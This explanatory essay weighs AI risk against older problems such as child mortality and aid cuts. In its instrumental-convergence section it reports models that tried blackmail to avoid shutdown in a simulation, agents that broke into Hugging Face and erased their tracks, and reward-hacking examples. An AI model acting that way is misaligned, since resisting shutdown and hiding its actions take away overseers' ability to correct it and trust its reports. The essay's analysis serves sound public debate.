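# Whether AI is the most serious challenge facing humanity, and what policy can do about it compared with older human problems

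## What "most serious" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. These systems have improved quickly in the 2020s, and some researchers, officials and campaigners now rank AI above every other threat to humanity. Others rank war, disease, poverty or climate change first. The disagreement matters for policy because governments have limited money and attention. It is hard to judge because people often mean different things by "most serious".

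Rankings from 2026 differ widely. On 16 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He gave nearly half of that day's remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). In the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), published eight months earlier, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th of 33 global risks for the next two years and 5th for the next ten. The insurer AXA's 2026 *Future Risks Report* surveyed both risk experts and the general public. The experts ranked AI and big data as the top risk for the first time, ahead of climate change. The public kept climate change first and moved AI from seventh place to second.

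Interviewers for the World Risk Poll spoke to 143,459 people in 140 countries, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *About the Poll*. They asked about ten everyday hazards. The foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) reports that road accidents worry the most people, followed by droughts, heatwaves and other prolonged severe weather, at 71%. AI is not in that ranking because it was not one of the ten hazards.

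### The questions behind the lists

Most of the spread comes from differences between the questions. The World Economic Forum asked 1,302 people from business, government, universities and civil society which single risk is most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026. AI came eighth, chosen by 4%, while 18% chose "geoeconomic confrontation", meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools as weapons between states. Respondents also scored the likely impact of every risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. AI's average score ranked 30th for the two-year period and 5th for the ten-year period.

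Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked AI 30th over a two-year horizon and 5th over a ten-year horizon. The Forum's press summary describes AI as "climbing from 30th" to 5th, which could be misread as a change of mind, but the same people gave both answers in the same few weeks. AI's ten-year rank rose by only one position from the previous year's survey. The Forum explains the low two-year rank by saying that respondents either see harm from AI as still distant or count it under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the rankings of those other risks partly reflect harm from AI.

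A single score for "likely impact" also hides what respondents believe about unlikely catastrophes. Someone who expects AI to do moderate damage but sees a one-in-fifty chance that it kills everyone must record both beliefs as one number from 1 to 7, and nobody reading the average can recover the second. The answers are also a year old, since the survey closed on 22 September 2025, and opinion can change a lot in that time. For example, the experts in AXA's 2025 edition ranked AI and big data fourth, according to Atlas Magazine.

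Guterres was urging governments to cooperate, not measuring how serious each threat is, and his list has changed with the occasion. In January 2025, according to Africanews (2025), he spoke of four "evils", beginning with uncontrollable conflicts. His three existential threats of September 2026 don't include war, yet at the same briefing he called de-escalation in the Middle East "priority one, priority two and priority three". Six days later he told the General Assembly that the future would depend on "four great tests of power". Hindustan Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* reports that he put peace and security first, followed by climate, AI and inequality. The list of three threats is therefore not evidence that he thinks war matters less than inequality.

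### Five senses of the phrase

Calling a problem the most serious can mean that it does the most harm now, that it could do the worst harm, that its possible harm is greatest when weighted by probability, that extra effort on it would achieve the most, or that it drives the other problems. The same problem can rank first by one of these measures and near the bottom by another.

*Most harm now* can be measured in deaths, the crudest unit. Health researchers prefer the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Someone who dies thirty years early accounts for 30 DALYs, and someone who lives ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health accounts for two. Harm at work is a large present harm that few people would call a threat to humanity. In the World Risk Poll, 16% of the workforce, about 610 million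 people, said that work had seriously harmed them in the past two years. Because the poll can't include people who died, Lloyd's Register Foundation uses the International Labour Organization's estimate of around 3 million work-related deaths a year.

People's sense of the greatest danger is a poor guide to death counts. According to the polling company Gallup, about one in ten US adults names politics as the top risk to their safety. Fewer name their own health, though health conditions account for over seven in ten US deaths.

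*Worst possible harm* is a measure of how bad things could get, regardless of probability. Two thresholds recur in the literature. A global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of the world's people, about 800 million today. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become, such as everyone living under a tyranny that can never end. A large enough asteroid could cause extinction, so on this measure it ties for first place with anything else that could. But NASA puts the chance of such an impact this century at essentially zero, according to *AI could possibly end humanity*, a September 2026 New York Times article by Broad and Metz.

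Public speakers use "existential" much more loosely than that. The political scientist Rafizadeh, defending Guterres's three threats, starts from risks that could "permanently halt humanity's progress", which is close to the strict definition. He then writes that small island states face existential risks from rising seas, which is true of the islands, but losing a country is different from losing humanity. Inequality qualifies on different grounds, as a "threat multiplier" that makes AI and climate change worse. The World Economic Forum sets a lower threshold still, defining a "global risk" as anything that would harm a significant proportion of the world's GDP, population or natural resources, which includes a deep recession. Calling AI a grave threat may therefore mean very different things on different lists.

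*Greatest expected harm* multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Broad and Metz report an estimate by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, from his book of 2020, *The Precipice*: a one-in-thirty chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic within a hundred years. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that such a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Then

8 billion × 1/30 ≈ 267 million expected deaths in a century, or about 2.7 million a year.

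That is close to the estimated toll of work-related deaths, although those deaths occur every year and an AI catastrophe will most likely never happen. The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If Ord's figure is ten times too high, the expected toll falls to about 270,000 a year. If one also counts the people who would have lived later, as longtermists do (they hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority), the toll becomes vastly larger. Much of the dispute over AI involves multiplying a probability that nobody can measure by a loss whose size depends on which people are counted.

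*Best use of the next unit of effort* is the sense closest to a policy decision, and here three tests are usual: scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how little is already done about it) and tractability (how much further effort would achieve). They fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (harm removed per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra dollar)

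The three factors stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. An invented example shows how extra money can do more good on a smaller problem. One disease kills 10 million people a year and receives $100 billion, while another kills 1 million and receives $100 million. If 10% more money would cut deaths from either disease by 1%, saving 100,000 lives from the larger one would cost $10 billion, or $100,000 a life. Saving 10,000 lives from the smaller one would cost $10 million, or $1,000 a life. The next dollar therefore does a hundred times more good on the smaller disease, even though the larger one kills ten times as many people. This result depends on the assumed effect of 10% more money. Researchers can estimate that effect from trials and budgets for a disease with a known vaccine, but for a danger that has not yet occurred, someone has to guess.

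*The problem that drives the others* is most serious in another sense, because reducing it should also reduce the rest. The usual example is inequality, which ranked as the "most interconnected" global risk in the World Economic Forum survey for the second year running. This is weaker evidence that inequality drives other problems than the label suggests. Each respondent was given ten risks drawn at random and, for each one, picked up to five others it was likely to trigger. The organisers then added up the links in both directions, so a risk can rank first because it causes many others or because many others cause it. For example, a link from recession to inequality adds as much to inequality's score as a link from inequality to unrest.

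AI may also be a driver of other problems, because it can help spread misinformation, which weakens the response to other crises. Somebody who judges seriousness by this effect might rank AI high even while its direct harm is still small.

### Which danger from AI

Before anyone can rank AI, they have to say which of its dangers they mean. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology could cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users" (quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). The first danger corresponds to *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The second corresponds to *misuse*, which is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon.

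Another danger is *structural risk*, which is harm from the way AI changes incentives and power among people, firms and states, without any single misuse or malfunction. Guterres had something like this in mind when he told the General Assembly of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a handful of companies and individuals.

Guterres's phrase "runaway AI" leaves unclear which he means. Rafizadeh thinks it most likely refers to systems that outgrow human oversight, which would be loss of control. But in Geneva in July, Guterres had said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "advancing at runaway speed" and that companies were deploying it faster than anyone could keep up. There, "runaway" describes the pace of an industry, which legislators could in principle slow without solving any technical problem about controlling machines.

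Rankings also depend on how deaths are assigned to causes. Suppose a group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills millions. An analyst could list the deaths under AI, pandemics or terrorism. Listing them under all three counts each person three times, and listing them only under pandemics hides AI's role. No convention is obviously right, but anyone comparing two problems has to apply the same one to both.

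### Grave and gravest

Calling AI a grave threat is different from calling it the gravest threat. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the first kind of claim on 7 September when he said that advanced AI left unchecked could pose "an existential risk to humanity", according to Raja (2026), in *UN*, a report for the Third World Network. Someone could fully agree with him and still think nuclear war is the greater danger. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which many leading AI researchers signed, likewise listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above them.

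To defend "gravest", one has to compare AI with each serious rival, using the same sense of the word and the same period. Few public statements attempt this. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, made a limited comparison of this kind when Broad and Metz interviewed him. Asked to choose between an AI that escapes a laboratory and kills millions and a virus that does the same, he called it no contest and said, "The worry is the virus." Both scenarios kill the same number of people, so his comparison depends only on which is more likely. It doesn't address the argument that AI might do something worse than kill millions, or the possibility that an AI could help make the virus.

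James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, offered a more general reason for caution in the same article: "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones." That habit may well explain some of the alarm about AI, but it is little help in judging whether the alarm is correct. The same habit would lead people to underrate war and disease, and a new danger has no track record that could show the fear is excessive.

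The debate has four positions. People who rank AI first argue that it could kill humanity or permanently take control from it, that the chance of this is unacceptably high, and that far too little effort goes into lowering it. People who put older problems first answer that war, disease, poverty and climate change do more harm, that the evidence for that harm is stronger, and that policy already has remedies which need only money and political will. A third group sees AI as fundamentally a human problem, because its dangers come from the people and institutions that build and use it. A fourth holds that laws, standards and inspection can manage AI as they have managed other powerful technologies.

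One person can hold several of these four positions at once because they concern different things. Ranking AI against older problems is a judgment about how much it matters, while calling it a human problem is a claim about the cause of the danger, and calling it governable is a claim about the remedy. Guterres, for example, counts runaway AI among his existential threats, but he also told the General Assembly, "The danger is technology without accountability."

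## The case for ranking AI first

The fullest argument for ranking AI above every other problem is *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It calls the challenges from advanced AI "the most pressing problems facing humanity today", meaning that further effort would do the most good there. The ranking therefore depends on how neglected AI is as well as on how bad the outcomes could be. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields, which could transform society as deeply as farming and the steam engine did. This could take decades or less, whereas the earlier changes took centuries, and it would bring dangers that include human extinction. 80,000 Hours also argues that too few people work on those dangers and that more work would help.

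Others reach a similar conclusion with shorter arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at everything. On the book's website, they write that this threat "seems uniquely pressing" (*Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who has warned about pandemics since 2015, went further in September 2026. He called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" and said it makes nuclear weapons "look like nothing", as Osmonbekov reports in *'A billion deaths'* (2026).

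Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work that today's AI systems build on. In May 2023, shortly after he left Google, he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, which he called "a huge risk too" (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). Fortune (2023) overstated this claim about timing when it introduced the remark by writing that even climate change doesn't compare to AI.

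The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, the best-known document behind these warnings, places extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so it also doesn't rank AI first. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton, Gates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and experts on pandemics and nuclear disarmament also signed, which the word "alongside" let them do without ranking their own subjects below AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said that the choice between risks was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'"

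Critics replied that AI companies gain when the public believes their products are powerful enough to end the world, and that some signatories kept funding the research they were warning about. These are reasons to discount the executives' signatures, but much weaker reasons to discount that of Hinton, who left his job at Google to speak freely.

### Whether AI will outperform people

80,000 Hours' argument depends on a forecast that AI systems will eventually do most of the work that people do. When cash machines took over one task, bank tellers moved to others. A machine that also ran the bank's computers, advised its customers and helped set its strategy would leave tellers no other tasks to move to.

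A company with an AI system that can do an engineer's work can run many copies of it. Estimates of how many could run at once range from thousands to hundreds of millions. If the copies can do AI research, they can build better systems, which can then do that research better. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion, and some argue that it could produce a century of progress in a decade.

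Several measurements support the forecast, though each covers only part of it. One is GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In mid-2023 the best models did slightly better than random guessing on it, and since early 2025 many have beaten human experts, sometimes by a wide margin. That is very fast progress, but exam questions have known answers and take minutes, while most jobs consist of other kinds of work. GPQA is also of little use for measuring later progress, because models already beat the experts on it.

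Programming gives better evidence because it is real work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a small research nonprofit, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that AI systems write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company did the counting itself, and the share of code AI writes is weak evidence of who decided what to build. Kokotajlo describes today's engineers as managers with AI employees, so their job has changed, but AI has not yet taken over the managing.

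The evidence is weakest for long tasks. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that AI systems can beat humans at AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but concedes that systems could not yet reliably do most work that takes days or longer. A research project takes months, and much of the difficulty is in choosing the question and noticing when the approach has failed.

These trends make it reasonable to take the forecast seriously, but they don't settle whether or when it will come true. 80,000 Hours calls it "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)" that systems will match people at the most valuable mental work within a decade. It also lists ways the rest of its scenario could fail. Chips, energy or data could run short. Physical work and long projects could prove hard to automate and hold back everything that depends on them. Past progress may have needed changes in institutions and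 culture, which more ideas don't provide. Even so, 80,000 Hours argues that a 10% chance of a rapid transformation would justify preparing for one. That is a sound reason to prepare but a weaker reason to put AI first, since a government could say the same about any large danger with a one-in-ten chance of arriving.

### How it could end in disaster

People who rank AI first describe three ways capable systems could lead to disaster: misuse, the seizure of power by a small group, and loss of control. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect most real cases to combine several causes.

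Gates worries most about misuse, which he considers more imminent than loss of control. AI can help researchers design new molecules, and he thinks it could also help a small group make a pathogen "worse than smallpox", which once took the resources of a state. In his 2026 annual letter, he ranked this risk above that of a pandemic like the one he warned about in 2015, according to Mint's *Bill Gates raises alarm over AI misuse*. By September he was saying that the danger had arrived. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI crossed the thresholds for biological and cyber danger early in the year.

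Gates's most quoted remark is that AI could drive events that cause "a billion deaths". Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, opens by writing that Gates can see a future in which AI wipes out humanity, but the quotation that follows doesn't support this, because Gates added that "it's pretty hard to get to 100%". A billion deaths would be a global catastrophe but would leave about seven billion survivors. Gates ranks AI first without predicting extinction, so readers who find talk of extinction far-fetched can't dismiss him on that ground. He hasn't shown that a group with an AI system and ill intent could get from a design to a working weapon, which would require making the pathogen, keeping it alive and spreading it. He also came to his view recently, since in July 2023 he wrote that the risks of AI were "real but manageable".

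A small group could use AI to seize power without any new weapon. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A group that controlled a vast AI workforce would depend on them far less, and 80,000 Hours argues that it would also have little reason to look after everyone else's interests. If nobody could ever remove the group, its rule would be an existential catastrophe even without any deaths.

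Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. Kokotajlo told the senators that if companies automate AI research, the humans in charge will resemble the board of a firm whose whole staff is AI. They would rely on explanations written by the AI systems while events moved faster and faster. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, put the worry more bluntly at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026. He told the audience to visit the Washington Zoo and see which species was in the cages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The comparison supports the idea that intelligence brings power, but it doesn't explain why a machine that people built to be useful would use its power against them.

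### Instrumental convergence

The usual answer is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. A system told to cure a disease can test more drugs if it has more money and computers, and it can't test any if it is switched off. A system that trades shares or proves theorems has the same reasons. A harmless goal could therefore lead a capable enough system into conflict with people who want the same resources or want to turn it off. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, compares this with building a house on an ant nest, where the builders bear the ants no malice but the ants are in the way.

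The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that the idea can carry this much weight. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

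The first claim is nearly a truism, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the last. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Someone who fears AI has to show that machines will lack such scruples to an extreme degree.

One argument for this starts from faults engineers have already seen. Developers often reward a system for something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment they rewarded a simulated agent for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Systems can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. An agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that faults like these will continue and that some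 will escape notice, but he thinks they fall far short of what the argument needs. Those agents were very simple, while a modern language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

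The other attempt is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. They defined the power that it has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Power in this sense is an agent's ability to do well in future, whatever it turns out to want. R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from there, including the present one. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

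Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a state that leads to more options gives an agent at least as much power as one that leads to fewer. A shut-down agent has no options left. Suppose that a patient agent can settle in any of five states, one of which is being switched off, and that the states get five different rewards at random. Being switched off has a one-in-five chance of getting the highest reward, so the agent does better by staying on in four cases out of five.

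Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof but makes three objections to what people infer from it. He argues that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will go on to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, and that an agent could want options in order to save whales.

He also proposes the odd remedy of replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most agents would choose to go there, and the danger would be easy to fix. But if a clever agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all equally dull, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

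The deepest objection concerns the shuffling. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If the two values were swapped, he would be a robber, but it isn't luck that he isn't one, because he didn't get his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either. The theorem therefore describes many imaginary agents and gives little information about the ones that companies will build.

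The best reply rests on how models behave rather than on the counting argument. GPT-4o's refusal shows that the model can recognise the right answer to a question, which is weak evidence about what a system does when carrying out a task. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. Such a system would give the same polite refusal. Chatonsky describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put sixteen leading models into a simulated company, gave them access to its emails and threatened them with shutdown. Most of them tried to blackmail the executive responsible, though they could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong. The values that training instils aren't random, but training rewards finishing the task, and staying switched on helps with that. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to erase the record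 of what they had done, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

This answers Thorstad's point about moral understanding fairly well but doesn't answer his point about degree. A model that blackmails one executive in a simulation researchers built around its replacement is far from being an agent that would disempower humanity to stay switched on. But Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, not that it won't happen. Loss of control is a danger with a plausible mechanism and some early symptoms, but nobody has shown that it is the likely result of building capable systems. Misuse and the seizure of power don't depend on any of this, because in those cases people supply the bad goals.

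### Irreversible harm and the money behind AI

People normally make a technology safe by learning from its accidents. Aircraft became safer because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. Grey and Segerie argue that this method fails by definition for existential risks because nobody could apply the lesson afterwards, so prevention has to work the first time.

Irreversibility is also the main reason people give for ranking AI above climate change. Chatonsky, who advises and invests in AI companies, thinks losing control of AI would be irreversible in a stronger sense than even severe climate change. He still calls climate change the "stronger known risk" and wants governments to treat it as the urgent certainty, and action on AI as a bet on preventing the worst outcome. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), a column in The Spectator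 Australia, does rank AI first. The columnist accepts a World Health Organization estimate that climate change will kill an extra quarter of a million people a year, but argues that even a one-in-twenty chance of losing everyone soon is worse. The multiplication is correct, so the dispute is about the one-in-twenty figure. The columnist presents it as roughly the most optimistic figure AI experts will give, but 80,000 Hours quotes Yann LeCun, one of the field's most prominent researchers, calling worries about extinction "preposterous".

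Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, independently of any probability estimate, that AI differs from other dangers because its usefulness attracts tens of billions of dollars in investment. Investors aren't putting that much into making superviruses, and private companies aren't competing to build ever larger nuclear weapons. Sanders told his panel that four companies would spend nearly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, which he equated to paying for the Manhattan Project every three weeks.

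The two authors compare this to a nuclear power plant that earns more the further its owners enrich the uranium, but ignites the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment. In their analogy, half a dozen companies are enriching as fast as they can, and each would rather take part than watch. Grey and Segerie describe the same pressure in less catastrophic terms, as a race in which companies release systems before testing them properly.

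The comparison distinguishes AI very well from engineered viruses but less well from climate change, because coal, oil and gas companies also make money from the activity that does the damage. It also rests on the assumption that the fatal level of enrichment exists, which is the point in dispute. The spending does establish that AI will keep getting more capable unless somebody intervenes, whereas investors won't improve engineered viruses if a government ignores them for a year.

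On 16 September 2026, after a closed briefing for members of Congress, Hinton said that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. He was setting a deadline for action, not predicting a catastrophe within a year. He called for a slowdown because "AI is designing better AI". Kokotajlo was more cautious about the same process when he testified two weeks later. He said that companies were only starting to train AI to do the whole of research, and he guessed at a 50% chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028. If Kokotajlo is right, people still direct the research for now, and Hinton's deadline has as much to do with how slowly legislatures act as with how quickly AI is improving.

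Nearly all the members who attended Hinton's briefing were Democrats. The only Republican, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, still accepted the basic argument, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026). He said even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior and independent species would be enough to take the danger seriously.

### How few people work on it

80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI. A 2025 analysis it cites counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but 80,000 Hours thinks this may be too low because the analysis covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people, and the World Health Organization employs over 8,000.

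The case for calling AI neglected rests on these counts. If the 2025 count is right, one recruit adds about 0.09% to the total effort on AI, or 0.03% if the true number is 3,000. One more employee at the World Health Organization adds about 0.01% to that organisation and a far smaller share to global health as a whole, so the gap is large on either count. People who know how to do the work may be scarcer than money, since Thorstad points out that one nonprofit concerned with existential risk from AI, the Future of Life Institute, received over $600 million. The 2025 count will also date quickly, because 80,000 Hours says the field has grown substantially, and senators were asking for briefings by the following autumn.

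Neglect doesn't show that more effort would succeed, and 80,000 Hours offers surprisingly little to show that it would. It argues that people have some influence over how things go because they choose to design and deploy AI. But people also choose war, and centuries of effort have not ended it. 80,000 Hours also says that the people with the most influence over AI often lack the incentive to use that influence well, because companies face pressure to move fast and politicians look to the next election. These incentives help explain why the field is neglected, but they are also a reason to expect progress to be hard.

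### Effects on every other problem

The remaining argument for putting AI first is that it will change all the other problems. 80,000 Hours points out that the Industrial Revolution made the world rich but also led to climate change and laid the groundwork for nuclear weapons. Someone ranking the world's problems in 1800 would have been right to put the steam engine near the top, even though it was killing very few people. AI could affect as much in less time. It could speed up medical research and clean energy, or it could speed up weapons design and help cause a war between great powers.

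Much of AI's effect could be good, which weakens this argument. Gates wrote in an August 2026 memo that AI would be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". If AI will soon help to cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, delaying it would mean more deaths, and its importance would be a reason to hurry. Calling AI the gravest threat because it changes everything assumes that the harm will outweigh the benefit. Gates sees "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course. 80,000 Hours is less certain. It admits that doubts about the speed of change make AI harder to weigh against problems such as factory farming, and that the risks are probably lower if AI changes the world only a little, or slowly.

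## The case for putting older problems first

People who put older problems first point to deaths that have already happened. About 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Cheap, proven care could have prevented most of those deaths. The case for ranking AI first depends on a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, whereas children already die of malaria and ways to stop those deaths already exist. On this view, governments should pay for remedies that work before paying for protection against a danger that may never arrive.

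### The toll today

Nearly half of those children were newborns. Complications of premature birth caused 36% of newborn deaths, and complications during labour and delivery caused another 21%. Malaria was the leading cause of death among children who survived their first month, causing 17% of deaths in that group, or roughly 440,000. Severe acute malnutrition killed more than 100,000 children directly and contributed to many other deaths by weakening resistance to disease.

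The leading infectious diseases account for 54% of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa but only 9% in Europe and North America. That gap is the best evidence that the deaths are avoidable, because rich countries have already avoided them.

Deaths from war and poverty are harder to count, because death certificates rarely name either as the cause. Children in fragile and conflict-affected countries are nearly three times as likely to die before the age of five as children elsewhere, so war does harm beyond deaths in battle, though some of the gap reflects poverty because many of these countries were already poor. The number of armed conflicts has reached a record, according to *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance* (Liang and Tian, 2026), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Wars also raise food and fuel prices for people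 far away. In June 2026, the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* cited an estimate that up to 45 million more people could face crisis-level hunger if the conflict in the Middle East ran past mid-year with oil above $100 a barrel.

A fuller count includes adults, and illness as well as early death. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) puts the world's total at 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, or about four months of healthy life lost for every person alive. Infectious diseases, poor nutrition and the dangers of pregnancy, birth and early infancy account for 681 million. Non-communicable diseases account for 1.80 billion, led by heart disease and stroke, which few people think of as threats to humanity. The researchers trace nearly half of the total to 88 risks that people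 can change, such as high blood pressure, air pollution and smoking.

These figures are also estimates, but their range is fairly narrow. The range for total DALYs is 2.57 to 3.08 billion, within about a tenth of the central figure. Views on the chance that AI kills everyone vary much more. Yann LeCun calls the idea "preposterous", while others put the chance at one in twenty or more.

Deaths of young children are well measured, but that doesn't necessarily make them a larger harm than AI. They have also fallen by more than half since 2000, which someone who ranks AI first could take as a sign that the world already has the problem under control. But the pace of improvement has slowed by more than 60% since 2015, and the earlier fall shows that the remedies work, which is a reason to keep paying for them.

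### What it costs to save a life

Evaluators who compare charities turn this kind of evidence into a cost per life saved. For a malaria programme, the basic calculation is

cost per life saved = cost per child protected ÷ (risk of dying of malaria × share of those deaths prevented)

Suppose, to take invented figures, that protecting a child for a year costs $6, that 4 in every 1,000 unprotected children would die of malaria in that year, and that the programme prevents 30% of those deaths. Then

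$6 ÷ (0.004 × 0.3) = $5,000 per life saved

An evaluator can check every input and correct any that are wrong, because the charity's accounts show the $6, surveys can measure the death rate, and a trial can measure the 30%. The result still depends heavily on where the charity works. Where malaria kills only 1 child in 1,000 each year, the same programme costs $20,000 per life saved.

Nobody can measure how many lives are saved by work to prevent an AI catastrophe. At $5,000 per life saved, $1 billion spent on older problems saves 200,000 people. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, $1 billion spent on preventing it would do as much good by lowering its probability by one in 40,000. People who rank AI first think a reduction that small is easy to achieve. People who put older problems first reply that nobody could tell whether the money had achieved it or had done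 nothing.

That reply is a strong objection to confident claims about what a dollar spent on AI risk achieves, but a weaker reason for spending nothing. Nobody can run a trial on preventing nuclear war either, and few people conclude that governments should stop trying to prevent it.

Saving children takes more than money. The WHO lists conflict, drug resistance and invasive mosquitoes among the reasons progress against malaria has slowed, and a larger budget for bed nets won't resolve the conflicts. The WHO and its partners claim that every dollar invested in child survival can bring "up to twenty dollars" in social and economic benefits. That figure is a best case, and it comes from organisations that need donors for this work.

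### Aid cuts and AI spending

Governments are now paying for less of this work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks official development assistance, the standard measure of government aid. Its main donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025 (OECD, *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025*, 2026), down from $215.1 billion in 2024 (OECD press release, 2026). This drop of 19%, or 23.1% after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, was the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounts for three-quarters of the fall, but 25 other donors also gave less.

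Aid had been unusually high for a few years because of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the cost of housing refugees inside donor countries, which also counts as aid. Some of the fall is therefore a return to normal, but most of it isn't, according to Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters*, which attributes the largest part to cuts in donors' core budgets. The OECD figures support this, since spending on ordinary development programmes, excluding refugees, emergencies and debt relief, fell by 26.3%.

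Health aid has probably been cut more than most other kinds of aid. The OECD projects that it will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, and that aid for malaria control will fall by up to 59.6%. These projections are rough, because donors haven't yet reported in detail how they spent their 2025 aid. The OECD assumed that each donor would keep dividing its aid as it did in 2024, so malaria aid will fall by less than projected if donors protect their malaria programmes while cutting others.

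The cuts strengthen the case for older problems by making them more neglected. If malaria aid falls by 59.6% and nothing else changes, an extra dollar becomes about two and a half times as large a share of what remains, and should do about that much more good. The true multiple is smaller because national budgets and foundations also pay for malaria control. The remaining aid may also work less well, since *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) reports that donors are delivering it less effectively.

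Private donors can replace only a little of the lost health aid. The funder Coefficient Giving has launched a $165 million fund to help countries through the loss, according to International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026). That is 2% to 3% of the $5 billion to $8 billion fall in health aid that the OECD projects.

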